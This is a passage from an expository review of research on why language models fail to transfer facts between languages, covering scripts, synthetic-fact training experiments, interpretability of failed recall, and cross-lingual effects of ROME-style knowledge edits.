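ECLeKTic scores depend heavily on the pair of languages. Goldman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.0 Pro transferred 23.5% of its facts from Portuguese to Japanese, and 100% from German to Indonesian. Indonesian isn't related to German, but both use the Latin alphabet. Across the models that Bajpai and colleagues tested, the HAT score averaged 79 for languages that share a script and 62 for those that don't. On school mathematics problems, the corresponding averages were 90 and 89. A change of script seems to make facts harder to recall but to have little effect on solving mathematics problems.

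Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, separated the effect of script from that of other language differences in five reasoning models, which write out a train of thought before they answer. They used ECLeKTic and a similar set of local questions called MultiLoKo. Their regression controlled for the model, the question's original language, and the model's reading-test score in the language it was answering in. Asking a question in a language that shared a script with the original raised the chance of a correct answer by 12 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13 on MultiLoKo. A shared language family made no significant difference. Surprisingly, after they controlled for script, neither did asking in the original language itself.

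Names are one likely reason that models do worse when the scripts differ. The models nearly always reasoned in English, so to answer a Japanese question about a Brazilian brewery, the model has to get from the Japanese spelling of the name to the Portuguese one. Bandarkar and colleagues started the model's reasoning with a sentence that gave the key name in its original language. Averaged over three models, this raised accuracy by 2.1 points when the scripts differed and by 0.5 when they matched. For the largest Qwen3 model, cross-script accuracy rose from 26.1% to 28.6% while same-script accuracy stayed at 32.7%, which closed a little over a third of the gap.

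They also trained two models on a few hundred examples of reasoning about what a name might have been before translation. The gains were small, with Qwen3-30B rising from 18.1% to 18.9% on ECLeKTic. But the training taught the models no new facts about the questions, so some of the answers they had previously missed must already have been in the weights.

Some names have no agreed spelling in another script, which can make a translated question harder for people as well as models. The regression can't distinguish this from a failure of transfer. The experiment with supplied names is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares the same questions with and without that help.

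### What a foreign exposure is worth

Researchers who test finished models don't know how often each fact appeared in the training text, or in which languages. Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026) solved this in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* by inventing facts and training models from scratch. The models had 360 million and 7 billion parameters, and their training text was split equally between two languages. The researchers inserted 2,048 facts about made-up things into this text, for example that Cultramive is a company that sells silver-plated bicycles. Each fact appeared in documents with many different wordings.

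The researchers divided the facts into 16 groups of 128. Facts appeared 0, 20, 100 or 1,000 times in each language, with one group for every combination. After training, the researchers tested the model on multiple-choice questions about each fact in both languages.

Take English as language *A* and Arabic as language *B*. For each fact *f*, let *N*ᴬ(*f*) and *N*ᴮ(*f*) be the number of exposures in English and Arabic. Gaber and colleagues modelled accuracy on the English questions as

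acc(*f*) = *α* + *β*ᴬ *N*ᴬ(*f*) + *β*ᴮ *N*ᴮ(*f*) + *ε*

Here *α* is the accuracy without any exposure, and *ε* is whatever the exposures don't explain. The coefficient *β*ᴬ is the gain in English accuracy from one English exposure, and *β*ᴮ is the gain from one Arabic exposure. Their cross-lingual equivalence score is

CLeq = 100 × *β*ᴮ / *β*ᴬ

A score of 100% would mean that reading a fact in Arabic helps a model answer English questions about it as much as reading it in English does. A score of 0% would mean that reading it in Arabic doesn't help at all, so a fact learned in one language cannot be used in the other. Researchers call this extreme compartmentalization. Because the score is a ratio, a model doesn't get a higher score just by learning all facts faster.

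For English and Arabic, an exposure to a fact in the other language helped the 360M model 0.9% as much as an exposure in the language of the question, averaged over the two directions. At that rate, the model needs about 111 exposures in the other language to gain as much as it does from one in the language of the question. The figure for English and Russian was 1.9%, or about 53 exposures. In the 7B model, the figure for English and Arabic was 5.9%, or about 17 exposures.

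These exchange rates are averages over the whole range of exposures. A model learns more from the first few readings of a fact than from later ones, so a straight line only approximates how it learns. The rates don't mean that the model suddenly can recall a fact in English after the 111th Arabic document.

The English–Arabic model did predict text slightly better than a model trained on only one language's half of the data, so the two languages helped each other, but evidently not by sharing facts. Von Rad and colleagues, however, found that their larger bilingual models did slightly worse.

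Gaber and colleagues also tried two existing remedies on the 360M model. Replacing some words in a document with their translations raised the score to only 2.2%. Training the model to have similar hidden states for matching English and Arabic passages raised it to only 2.5%, which suggests that a shared meaning space may not be enough to make facts learned in one language usable in the other.

### Two copies of English

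Arabic differs from English in grammar, script and much else, so the low scores could have many causes. To isolate one, Gaber and colleagues made a second English. Every token in a model's vocabulary has a number. If the vocabulary has *V* tokens, they rewrote token *t* in the second copy as

*t*′ = *t* + *V*

With a vocabulary of *V* = 65,536 tokens, token 500 in the first copy of the language becomes token 66,036 in the second. The two copies have the same grammar, words and tokenization, but nothing in the model's input identifies token 500 and token 66,036 as the same word.

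It never found out. Facts learned in one English were useless in the other, even when the ordinary training text was identical in both copies. The researchers then let each token share part of its embedding with its twin, or started the twins with identical embeddings and left them free to change:

| Relation between the two copies' tokens | CLeq |
|---|---|
| Separate | −2.6% |
| Separate, 7B model | −1.5% |
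| Separate, same training text in both copies | −0.1% |
| 20% of each embedding shared | 8.6% |
| 50% of each embedding shared | 82.7% |
| Identical at the start of training | 78.6% |
| Identical at the start, same training text | 84.6% |

Small negative scores are noise around zero. As the twins came to share their whole embedding, the score approached 100%, so the measure can detect full transfer.

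The embeddings help explain the result. After training with separate tokens, the two copies had similar overall structures, and a linear transformation could largely align them, but inside the model a token was not close to its twin. Zhou and colleagues found something similar in models that share no weights, but here a single model had in effect learned English twice. Starting the twins together helped a great deal, but training then moved them somewhat apart, and some of the transfer was lost.

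Separate tokens are therefore enough to cause compartmentalization. But the cloned languages don't share any tokens, not even digits or punctuation marks. Real languages usually share a few, which may be why English and Arabic did slightly better than the two Englishes.

In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum and colleagues (2025) give a more general account of when a model keeps languages apart. They trained small models on artificial languages. Some models developed unified representations and others separate ones, and facts transferred between languages only in the unified models. Which kind developed depended on how closely each fact was tied to the language it appeared in and how easily the model could tell the languages apart. The cloned-English result fits this account well, because two completely separate sets of tokens make the languages as easy to tell apart as possible.

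### Translating Arabic word by word

If separate tokens are the problem, giving two languages the same tokens should help. Gaber and colleagues replaced each Arabic word with an English one from a dictionary and kept the Arabic word order and grammar. The Arabic sentence for "The disjoint languages failed to share knowledge" became "failed the languages the disjoint in sharing the knowledge". The replacement is reversible, so users would still read and write ordinary Arabic.

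With this change, English and Arabic scored 12.6% in the 360M model and 12.5% in the 7B model. English and Russian rose to 23.3%. One native exposure now had about the same effect as eight foreign ones for Arabic and four for Russian. The models also predicted English text slightly better than before, although the rewritten Arabic took up more tokens and the model saw about 23% fewer Arabic documents.

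Three control experiments tested whether shared tokens alone had produced the gain:

- Shuffling the dictionary, so that each Arabic word became an unrelated English one, lowered the score to 3.0%.
- Spelling the Arabic words in Latin letters, without translating them, gave −0.3%.
- Letting the two Englishes use the same token numbers for different pieces of text gave −2.6%, the same as fully separate tokens.

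The tokens have to mean the same thing in both languages. This could explain why earlier work found that Latin spelling helps mainly with related languages. Spanish and Italian share many words that look alike and mean the same, while Arabic and English share few.

Because this method gives Arabic and English the same tokens, the model can't distinguish between the two languages in its output, so someone has to set the output language in advance. Keeping separate tokens that share 99% of their embeddings solves this problem, and the score was still 10.5%.

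A score of 12.6% is still far below the nearly 100% that the two Englishes reached with fully shared embeddings. Gaber and colleagues suggest that grammar and flaws in the dictionary may account for the difference. Names could also explain a large part of it. A dictionary presumably has no entry for "Cultramive", and the program spells out unlisted Arabic words letter by letter. The company's name, which is the subject of the question, would then have different tokens in the two languages even after the translation. That would fit Bandarkar and colleagues' finding that names are a particular obstacle between scripts. A second dataset, built around common human names, partly guards against results that depend on strange words, but it doesn't by itself show how much of the remaining gap comes from names.

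### Persian without Einstein

In *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*, Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) removed real facts, such as that Albert Einstein died in Princeton, from the training data in one language. They took a model with 572 million parameters that had learned English and continued its training on Persian, with some English mixed in to prevent forgetting. Before the Persian training, they deleted every Persian sentence that mentioned the subject of any of their 500 facts. If the model still correctly gave Einstein's place of death in Persian, it had either transferred the fact from English or guessed.

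To make guessing harder, they had the model choose between the right answer and four similar ones. Picking at random gives 20%. The original English model, which had never trained on Persian, got 26.0%, so they treated this as the floor. The results depended on what they had removed:

| Persian training text | Accuracy in Persian |
|---|---|
| None | 26.0% |
| Complete | 46.6% |
| Without sentences that name subject and answer together | 40.0% |
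| Without any sentence that names the subject | 32.4% |
| Without a similar amount of unrelated text | 47.2% |

Deleting only the sentences that contained both "Einstein" and "Princeton" was not enough, probably because the model could still connect the two names across neighbouring sentences. Deleting unrelated text made no real difference, so the drop to 32.4% came from removing the facts, not from reducing the amount of text.

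Without the subjects, the model scored 6.4 points above the floor, compared with 20.6 points for the model that had read everything. Transfer alone reproduced less than a third of the improvement, but it wasn't zero. The model got 39.9% of the Persian questions right when it knew the answer in English, and 24.4% when it didn't. In the original English model these figures were 27.5% and 24.1%, so the difference can't be due only to some facts being easier than others.

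The facts that transferred were mostly about subjects that English text mentions very often. For subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions, accuracy in Persian was close to the floor even when the model answered correctly in English. For subjects with 100,000 to 10 million mentions, it was 46 to 51%. Facts about Iranian people and places had a transfer score of 25.0%, against 41.5% for other facts. Their subjects had a median of 284 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for the rest.

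Overall accuracy in Persian rose from 32.4% to 42.4% when randomly chosen wrong answers replaced similar ones. Someone who doesn't know where a person with an Iranian name was born can still guess that it wasn't Oslo. Some of the apparent transfer in easier tests, possibly including ECLeKTic, may be this kind of guesswork.

The deletion removed names as well as facts. A model that has never seen Einstein's name in Persian has to work out from the spelling whom the question is about. A person who knew all about Einstein in English might struggle with that too. Oji and colleagues tried putting the names back in neutral sentences, but accuracy fell further, to 28.0%. They suspect that repeating the same few sentences may itself have done harm, so the test doesn't show how much the unfamiliar names mattered. Unfamiliar names are less of a concern in Gaber and colleagues' study, because many of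 their facts appeared in both languages and the model had plenty of chances to see the names in each.

### Do larger models share more?

Li and colleagues were more hopeful in 2024. According to Gaber and colleagues, Li's group found that gaps in knowledge between languages narrow as models grow, and concluded that languages align spontaneously in larger models. Gaber and colleagues attribute the disagreement to what each group measured.

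The gap in accuracy between two languages can shrink without any transfer between them. For example, a small model might answer 60% of questions correctly in English and 20% in Arabic, where the facts appear less often. A larger model, which learns more from each mention, might answer 95% and 80%. The gap falls from 40 points to 15, but both models could have learned all their Arabic answers from Arabic text. CLeq avoids this problem by dividing the value of an exposure in the foreign language by the value of one in the native language.

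By that measure, increasing model size raised the result for English and Arabic from 0.9% to 5.9% but did not improve the result for the two Englishes. Results from finished models are also mixed. In the Qwen 2.5 family, Goldman and colleagues found that the transfer score rose quickly up to 14 billion parameters and only slowly after that. HAT scores for Gemma 3 on ECLeKTic were 48, 56, 64 and 64 at 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. Larger models seem to share more knowledge between languages, up to a point, but much of their advantage in other languages comes from having learned more facts overall.

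The 0.9% figure is not a reliable estimate for the largest models, which are trained on dozens of languages. Their training text includes translations, dictionaries and pages that mix languages, all of which could teach a model which words correspond. Gaber and colleagues used Arabic text machine-translated from an English collection, but made sure the model was never trained on the same document in both languages. They also stopped after the first stage of training, whereas commercial models go through several more.

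The ECLeKTic scores support the same conclusion. Gemini 3 Flash transferred 78% of the facts it knew to other languages, and these facts came from articles that may have had only a hundred readers in a year. If a large model needed 111 foreign exposures to match one native exposure, it would rarely have read such obscure facts often enough. Either it learns far more from each exposure than the small models did, or it has seen or guessed more of the answers than the test's design accounts for, and probably both.

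The small models are better evidence of why facts fail to transfer between languages than of how much is lost. Ordinary training doesn't require a model to learn that two tokens mean the same thing, and facts failed to transfer between the two copies of English even in the 7B model. In larger models, facts still fail to transfer mainly between languages with different scripts, which also share the fewest tokens. To measure the loss directly, a developer would have to plant invented facts in the training text of a large commercial model, in known amounts and languages.

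## Whether a failed answer means missing or unreachable knowledge

Suppose a model answers "Buddhism" when someone asks it in English for the main religion of Thailand, but answers "İslam" instead of "Budizm" when asked in Turkish. The tests in the last section would count this as a failure of transfer, but they wouldn't show what went wrong inside the model. There are at least four possibilities.

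The model may have learned the fact from English text in a form that only English questions can use. It may keep a separate record for each language, and the Turkish one may be weak or wrong. It may have a single record that the Turkish question doesn't reach. Or the question may reach the record and retrieve the idea of Buddhism, but the model fails to produce the Turkish word for it.

| Explanation | Middle layers during the Turkish question | What could help without leaving Turkish | Effect of an English edit on Turkish |
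|---|---|---|---|
| Never available | No trace of the right answer | Only training on Turkish text with the fact | None |
| Separate records | A weak or wrong answer | More training on such text | None |
| Not reached | No trace of the right answer | A clearer question or more attempts | Appears once the question gets through |
| Not converted | The right answer, perhaps as an English word | A better step from idea to word | Appears if the new answer converts |

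This model answers correctly when asked in English, as it would under any of the four explanations. Translating the question can therefore recover the answer without showing why the Turkish question failed. Changes that keep the question in Turkish and add no facts are more informative.

### How a model recalls a fact

In 2023 Geva and colleagues described three steps by which English models complete a sentence such as "The main religion in Thailand is". Early layers enrich the hidden state at "Thailand", the subject, with things the model associates with the country, such as Bangkok and Buddhism. Information about the relation ("main religion") and the subject then moves to the last token, where the model predicts the next word. Finally, attention layers extract the matching item, called the object.

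Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, looked for these steps in three multilingual models, XGLM, EuroLLM and mT5. To locate the enrichment, they added noise to the subject, which lowered the score of the right answer, and then restored the original activity in one place at a time to see how much the score recovered. Early feed-forward blocks at the end of the subject mattered a great deal in EuroLLM and mT5, as in English models, but not in XGLM. Late feed-forward blocks also mattered in all three, whereas in English models attention contributes most in the late layers.

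They then used activation patching to copy the last token's state from an English sentence into a sentence in another language. For example, the English sentence might be "The capital of France is" and the Spanish one might be about the capital of the United Kingdom. If the copied state contains only the relation, the Spanish sentence should still end in "Londres". If the state also contains the output language, the sentence should end in "London", and if it already contains the object, the sentence should end in "Paris". In XGLM and EuroLLM, the relation appeared in the last token's state first, then the language, then the object. In mT5, the relation and the language appeared at about the same time.

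An ending like "London" means that an instruction formed in English worked on a subject the model had read in Spanish. Fierro and colleagues concluded that models represent subjects and relations largely independently of language, but that extraction is language-specific.

However, they studied only correct answers, so their results show how recall works when it succeeds. XGLM completed 418 facts correctly in Turkish, one of their languages, compared with 1,812 in English. That difference partly reflects the sentence format, because for XGLM they could use only sentences that end with the answer, which is awkward in Turkish, where the verb usually comes last. mT5, which can fill a blank anywhere in a sentence, completed 1,058 facts correctly in Turkish and 1,543 in English.

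### Where wrong answers go wrong

Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, examined facts that a model got right in English but wrong in another language. They tested LLaMA2-7B in 12 languages and BLOOM-560M in seven, using the logit lens to track the rank of the right answer through the layers. On average, the right answer rose in the middle layers, as it did when the model succeeded, but a wrong answer overtook it near the end. For example, when they asked LLaMA2 in Chinese for the capital of Canada, "Ottawa" appeared in English in the middle layers, but the model's final answer was the Chinese word for "Toronto".

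To test whether the last layers were at fault, they replaced them with a simple formula. If *h*ₙ is the hidden state at a late layer *n*, the final hidden state is approximately

*h*(final) ≈ *W h*ₙ + *b*

The researchers estimated *W* and *b* for each language from questions the model had answered correctly. Skipping the last layers in this way raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% for LLaMA2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% for BLOOM, a net correction of about 15% of each model's errors. A better replacement for those layers might correct more, but we can't tell from the average ranks how many errors follow the Ottawa pattern.

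Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, gave Llama-3.2-3B unfinished sentences in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish, and it completed 21.3% correctly. In 21.7% of the failures, the right answer ranked first in English around layer 21, but the model then failed to convert it into the language of the sentence. In the other 78.3%, the right answer never ranked first in English.

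Wang and colleagues mainly blame the conversion, while Lu and colleagues trace only about a fifth of failures to it. Much of the disagreement probably comes from what each group counted. Wang's group started from facts the model knew in English, whereas Lu's group counted every failure, and some of their 78.3% are presumably facts that the model doesn't know in any language. The groups also worded their prompts differently. Wang's ended with "The answer is:", while Lu's group used prompts such as "The main religion in Thailand is", which a model can continue in many ways that don't name a religion.

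Lu's group found signs that the model often failed to identify which relation the prompt was about. In the middle layers, the word for the relation, such as "religion", ranked first at the last token for 43.3% of English prompts but only 32.7% of prompts in other languages. Putting five solved examples in the prompt largely closed this gap. The group then averaged the hidden states from such prompts across all relations and languages, and added the result to an early layer when the prompt had no examples.

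For the conversion problem they used a second vector. Llama could translate 56.1% of the answers when asked to, so it often knew the word it had failed to produce. The vector was the average difference between the hidden states in the two tasks:

Δ = mean *h*(translating) − mean *h*(recalling)

Adding Δ at layer 21 raised the share of successful conversions from 39.6% to 67.7%. Using both vectors raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points, and by 37.6 points in the weakest language.

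Neither vector contains Thailand's religion or any other fact, so many of the recovered answers must already have been in the weights. Some could be guesses, though, because there are few major religions, colours and classes of animal, and a model nudged towards naming a religion will sometimes name the right one by chance. *PolyFact* (2026) also cites evidence that further training on translated text can improve a model's translations without improving its recall across languages.

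### The same answer from separate records

To tell separate records from a shared one, Ifergan, Choshen and colleagues (2024), in *Beneath the Surface of Consistency*, changed the facts. For each language, they took 500 facts that a model knew, edited the model to give a false answer to each, and checked whether the false answer also turned up in the other languages. Their sharing score for a pair of languages is

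(facts changed in both languages) / (facts changed in the edited language)

They compared this with consistency, the share of facts known in one language that the model also knows in the other. They tested models with about 7 billion parameters on CLIKE, a collection of facts they built in 13 languages. In BLOOM-7B, the most multilingual of the models, consistency between languages with different scripts averaged 36%, but sharing averaged only 8.4%.

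Edits spread best among languages that share a script, such as English, French, Italian and Spanish, or Russian, Ukrainian and Bulgarian. But answers in the Cyrillic languages agreed more with those in the Latin-script languages than with one another, which suggests that agreement between languages is a poor guide to whether they share stored knowledge.

When an edit in one language spreads to another, the two languages must share something. An edit that doesn't spread is weaker evidence that their records are separate, because it may have changed only the path from one language's questions to a shared record. The 8.4% is therefore more a minimum for how much the languages share than an estimate of it.

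Ifergan and colleagues also found that models knew 42.5% of the facts in at least one language, 27.6% in their best language and 11.8% in an average one. The gap suggests that models hold a lot of knowledge that most questions fail to reach. But a single correct answer across 13 languages, with up to three wordings in each, was enough to count a fact as known, so the 42.5% includes some lucky guesses.

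The clearest candidate for separate storage is Chinese in the Qwen models, which Alibaba trains heavily on both Chinese and English. Ifergan's group found that Qwen-7B's knowledge in Chinese covered many facts but was largely distinct from its knowledge in English, both in which facts it included and in how edits spread between the languages.

A different method gives a similar result. In *Adversarial Concept Search* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the researchers treat an answer in another language as a combination of a fact and a language. They suppose that recall fails more often when the two overlap in the hidden state and interfere with each other. Let *a* be the vector for a fact, taken from the English question, and *b*₁ to *b*ₖ a set of perpendicular directions that are prominent in ordinary text in the other language. Their measure of interference then comes to

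(|cos(*a*, *b*₁)| + … + |cos(*a*, *b*ₖ)|) / (*k* + 1)

Among facts a model knew in English, higher interference predicted more failures in the other language. This held for two Llama models and Qwen2.5-14B, except for Chinese in Qwen. The proposed explanation is that Qwen represents some facts directly in Chinese, so it doesn't need to combine an English-based fact with the Chinese language.

### Failures within one language

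Models also fail to recall facts even when the language stays the same. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and had it either complete the sentence or answer a question. They also asked four questions about each fact without the passage, two in each direction. For example, one might ask where Oasis played their first gig, and another which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

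If *g*(*q*) is the share of correct attempts at task *q*, their definitions are:

- A model encodes a fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for at least one of the two tasks with the passage.
- It knows the fact if *g*(*q*) > 0.5 for all four questions without it.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of the facts directly, and they still failed to recall 11 to 12% when they could think before answering. Thinking recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that the reasoning models had encoded but could not recall directly, but 5 to 20% of those they had not encoded.

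The definitions exaggerate the gap between encoding and recall. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing each task, independently of the others. It will pass at least one of two tasks 99% of the time but all four of another set only 66% of the time, even though the passage made no difference. Comparing question directions avoids this problem because the number of questions is equal. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts when asked in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reversing multiple-choice questions did not make them harder for any of the models, which could recognise answers they failed to produce.

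*On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes more extreme cases from earlier work, in which a model ranked the right answer above all the wrong ones but never produced it, even after a great many attempts.

All this makes it more plausible that a model asked in Turkish fails to retrieve a fact it has stored. But Calderon and colleagues did not vary the language, and rewording a question had no significant effect in their tests. A Turkish question differs from an English one in more than wording, so their percentages may not apply to it.

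### Asking in several languages

If knowledge is present but hard to reach, a different route may find it. Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, had models work out their answers in other languages before replying in the language of the question. They used ECLeKTic, whose facts come from a single language's Wikipedia, and part of CLIKE, whose facts are more widely available. Their results include these percentages of correct answers:

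| Method | ECLeKTic | CLIKE |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 38.4 | 54.6 |
| Reason in the language of the question | 44.6 | 62.1 |
| Reason in English | 47.6 | 66.2 |
| Consider where the fact comes from, then choose a language | 53.1 | 70.4 |
| Combine 13 attempts in the language of the question | 50.6 | 61.2 |
| Combine attempts in many languages | 54.0 | 72.3 |

The language a model reasons in can affect whether it answers correctly. When asked in Italian where the Argentine lawyer Rubén Saúl Stiglitz took his law degree, the model reasoned in English and gave the obvious guess, the University of Buenos Aires. When it could choose the language, it picked Spanish because of his name and correctly answered the National University of La Plata.

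Diskind and colleagues attribute most of the improvement to the change of language, but their controls support this better for CLIKE than for ECLeKTic. Combining many languages gained 17.7 points on CLIKE, where 13 attempts in the original language would have gained 6.6. On ECLeKTic, the corresponding gains were 15.6 and 12.2 points. Letting the model choose a language for each of 13 attempts did better on ECLeKTic, with 59.3%, so language does matter for these facts, but much of the failure seems to be unreliable recall.

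In *Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance*, Piratla, Jain and colleagues (2025) propose that these gaps arise mainly because a model's answers vary more when the question isn't in the language of the source. They raised transfer scores by up to 12 points by combining answers to reduce this variation. If a model correctly answers "Budizm" on four of ten attempts and names various other religions on the rest, it has probably reached the fact some of the time, which would make access to a fact a matter of degree.

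How much reasoning in English helps also depends on the language of the question. On CLIKE, reasoning in English instead of Japanese raised accuracy on Japanese questions from 52.6% to 67.2%, and reasoning in English instead of Bengali raised accuracy on Bengali questions from 44.8% to 61.2%. For French it made almost no difference (70.7% and 70.5%), apparently because models can already reach most of the same knowledge in French. Differences in script can't fully explain this pattern, because Chinese questions gained less than a point.

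### Which explanation fits which failure

When a fact is rare in English and absent from the other language, as in the Persian experiment by Oji and colleagues, the best explanation for a failed answer is that the knowledge was never available. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the more often a fact appears in a language's training text, the more often models recall it in that language. We would expect this if models kept a separate record of the fact for each language, although facts that are common in one language also tend to be common in others.

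Local facts can be harder for a model to reach in English than in the local language. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected exam questions in 91 languages and had them translated into English. On facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.2% in the original languages and 63.3% in English. Flawed translation may account for part of the difference, because the model also scored 5.6 points lower in English on subjects such as mathematics, where the region shouldn't matter. Many weaker open models scored higher in English overall, which suggests that their limited command of the original languages lowered their scores more than translation did.

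Failed access or conversion is most plausible for well-known facts. Thailand's religion appears in plenty of Turkish text, so if a model asked about it in Turkish wrongly answers "İslam", the least likely explanation is that the knowledge was never available. If the model answers correctly after seeing a few solved examples in Turkish about other countries, the original question probably didn't make clear what it was asking for. If "Buddhism" appears in the middle layers but the model still outputs "İslam", the conversion into Turkish probably failed. If neither happens, the model's Turkish record of the fact may be wrong, and editing its English record would help test that.

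Gaber and colleagues found that small models hardly share facts between languages during training. That finding can describe the same outcome as knowledge being present but unreachable. Training on English text changes the weights so that English questions lead to a fact, but it doesn't have to make Turkish questions lead to it too. The fact is then stored in the weights, but a direct Turkish question can't retrieve it.

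A model that can reason may get around this by first translating the question into English. Arjun could do the same when his aunt asks about the pharmacy, by stopping to recall what his colleague told him in English. He would then give her the right closing time, though his Hindi sentence would still be out of date.

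## Why an edit made in one language often fails in others

When engineers edit a fact in a language model using English, the model's English answers change, but often most of its answers in distant languages don't. The best-known editing methods calculate their changes with an explicit formula, so researchers can work out how much effect an English edit has when the model is asked about the fact in Hindi, and compare that with the effect needed to change the answer.

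### A feed-forward block as a memory

These methods belong to a family called locate-then-edit. The engineer picks a layer that seems to matter for recalling facts and rewrites some of its weights. The family treats the feed-forward block of that layer as a memory. If *k* is the vector that reaches the second of the block's two grids of numbers and *W* is that grid, the block's output is

*v* = *W k*

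Here *k* is the key and *v* is the value. At the last token of "Arve Hjalmar Holmen", the key identifies the man, and the value adds information about him to the hidden state. An edit changes *W* so that the same key produces a different value. Verma and colleagues use this description to explain what the methods write. They don't offer it as a full account of recall, which takes several steps.

Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced ROME (rank-one model editing) in 2022. It changes one fact at a time. To get the key, it runs the model on the subject's name after various random openings and averages the results. To find the new value, it freezes the weights and adjusts the block's output at the name until the model gives the desired answer. If *v*′ is the value it arrives at, the edit has to add

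*r* = *v*′ − *W k*

Many changes to *W* would do this. ROME picks the one that least disturbs the outputs for other keys:

Δ*W* = *r* (*C*⁻¹*k*)ᵀ / (*k*ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*)

The grid *C* records which directions the keys of ordinary text tend to point in. Verma and colleagues estimated it from about 400,000 tokens of Wikipedia. Multiplying by its inverse steers the change away from directions common among other keys. The small T turns a column of numbers into a row, and dividing by the denominator, a single number, makes Δ*W k* equal *r* exactly.

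MEMIT, from the same group, writes many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. It computes the best overall fit, because meeting every constraint exactly could damage the model. AlphaEdit (Fang et al., 2025) removes the part of MEMIT's change that would act on the directions existing keys use most. This protects other knowledge but can weaken the edit.

### How much of an edit reaches another language

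Suppose an engineer has used ROME to correct the Holmen story in English, and a user now asks about him in Hindi. His name in Devanagari has its own key, *k*(hi). At that key, the edit changes the block's output by

Δ*W k*(hi) = *α r*(en), where *α* = *k*(en)ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*(hi) / *k*(en)ᵀ*C*⁻¹*k*(en)

The Hindi question gets the English change multiplied by *α*. If the two keys were identical, *α* would be 1. If the English key were (1, 0), the Hindi key (0.1, 1), and *C* made no difference, *α* would be 0.1 and the Hindi question would get a tenth of the change. At layer 20 of Llama-3.1-8B, Verma and colleagues found an average *α* of 0.212 for German, 0.086 for Chinese, 0.025 for Hindi and 0.015 for Urdu.

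They then checked the answers of this model and of Google's Gemma-3-4B, using a collection of deliberately false facts called CounterFact. An edit succeeded if the model afterwards considered the new answer more probable than the original one. For edits made in English, the success rates were:

| Method and model | English | German | Hindi | Urdu | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, Llama | 50.8% | 72.6% | 49.6% | 46.7% | 33.6% |
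| AlphaEdit, Llama | 97.0% | 89.6% | 58.7% | 54.1% | 57.9% |
| ROME, Gemma (layer 20) | 84.7% | 73.7% | 59.7% | 56.3% | 55.2% |

The first row is poor evidence about transfer, because ROME succeeded only about half the time in English itself. (MEMIT's success rate in English was only 5.2%.) In the other two rows, which are more useful, the edits usually worked in English and German but much less often in the other three languages.

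The 55% rate in Chinese includes cases in which the model already preferred the false answer before the edit, so it doesn't mean that half of the edits transferred. The average shift in the model's preference is a better measure of transfer. With ROME on Gemma, an English edit typically multiplied the odds of the new answer over the old one by 3.0 in English and 1.6 in German, but by only 1.15 in Hindi, 1.05 in Urdu and 1.02 in Chinese. With ROME on Llama, the average shift in Hindi, Urdu and Chinese was slightly towards the original answer.

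Editing many facts together adds another problem. With MEMIT, part of the change meant for one subject reaches the others in the batch. In Hindi and Urdu, this spillover was 8 to 20 times as large as the change that reached the intended subjects, compared with 4 to 5 times in German.

### Splitting the gap

Making the keys more similar across languages is an obvious remedy for a small *α*, but it helped much less than one might expect when Verma and colleagues tried it. To see why, we need to know what an edit in the other language would have done.

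Let *r*(de) be the change that ROME would make if it edited the same fact in German. The English edit delivers *α r*(en), so the gap between what German needs and what it gets is

*g* = *r*(de) − *α r*(en)

The German change can always be split into a part along the English one and a part at right angles to it:

*r*(de) = *γ r*(en) + *r*⊥

Substituting this into the first equation gives

*g* = (*γ* − *α*) *r*(en) + *r*⊥

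The two parts are perpendicular, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up. Dividing by the squared length of *r*(en) puts different facts on the same scale:

‖*g*‖² / ‖*r*(en)‖² = (*γ* − *α*)² + ‖*r*⊥‖² / ‖*r*(en)‖²

The first term is large when the other language receives too much or too little of the English change. The second is large when that language needs a change in a direction that the English edit doesn't include at all.

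Imagine the English edit as a push of one kilometre due east. On average, German needed to go 470 metres east and 913 metres north, and the English edit moved it 212 metres east. Putting these averages into the formula gives

(0.470 − 0.212)² + 0.913² ≈ 0.90

This is an approximation, since the square of an average isn't the average of the squares. It corresponds to a remaining distance of about 950 metres, mostly north. Hindi started about 930 metres from its destination, which was 231 metres east and 901 north. The English edit brought it only about 6 metres closer.

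### Better-matched keys

To bring the keys together, Verma and colleagues gave Llama further training on parallel facts in the five languages. The training rewarded similar hidden states at the end of a subject's name when the fact was the same. It raised *α* from 0.212 to 0.858 for German and from 0.025 to 0.618 for Hindi. Applying the same formula to their averages, and adding the ROME success rates, gives:

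| English edit tested in | Gap before | Gap after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0.90 | 0.88 | 72.6% | 61.2% |
| Hindi | 0.85 | 1.03 | 49.6% | 50.2% |
| Urdu | 0.81 | 0.97 | 46.7% | 59.2% |
| Chinese | 0.98 | 1.00 | 33.6% | 39.5% |

After the training, the change needed in German was 486 metres east and 861 metres north. The English edit now moved German 858 metres east, which was 372 metres too far, and left it 861 metres too far south. Better-matched keys deliver more of the English change, but they don't alter its direction. Even a push of exactly 486 metres east would have left a gap of 0.74. In Hindi, the stronger push left the model slightly further from its destination than no edit would have.

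The extra training also lowered accuracy on a test of reasoning about pairs of sentences by 4 to 8 points in every language.

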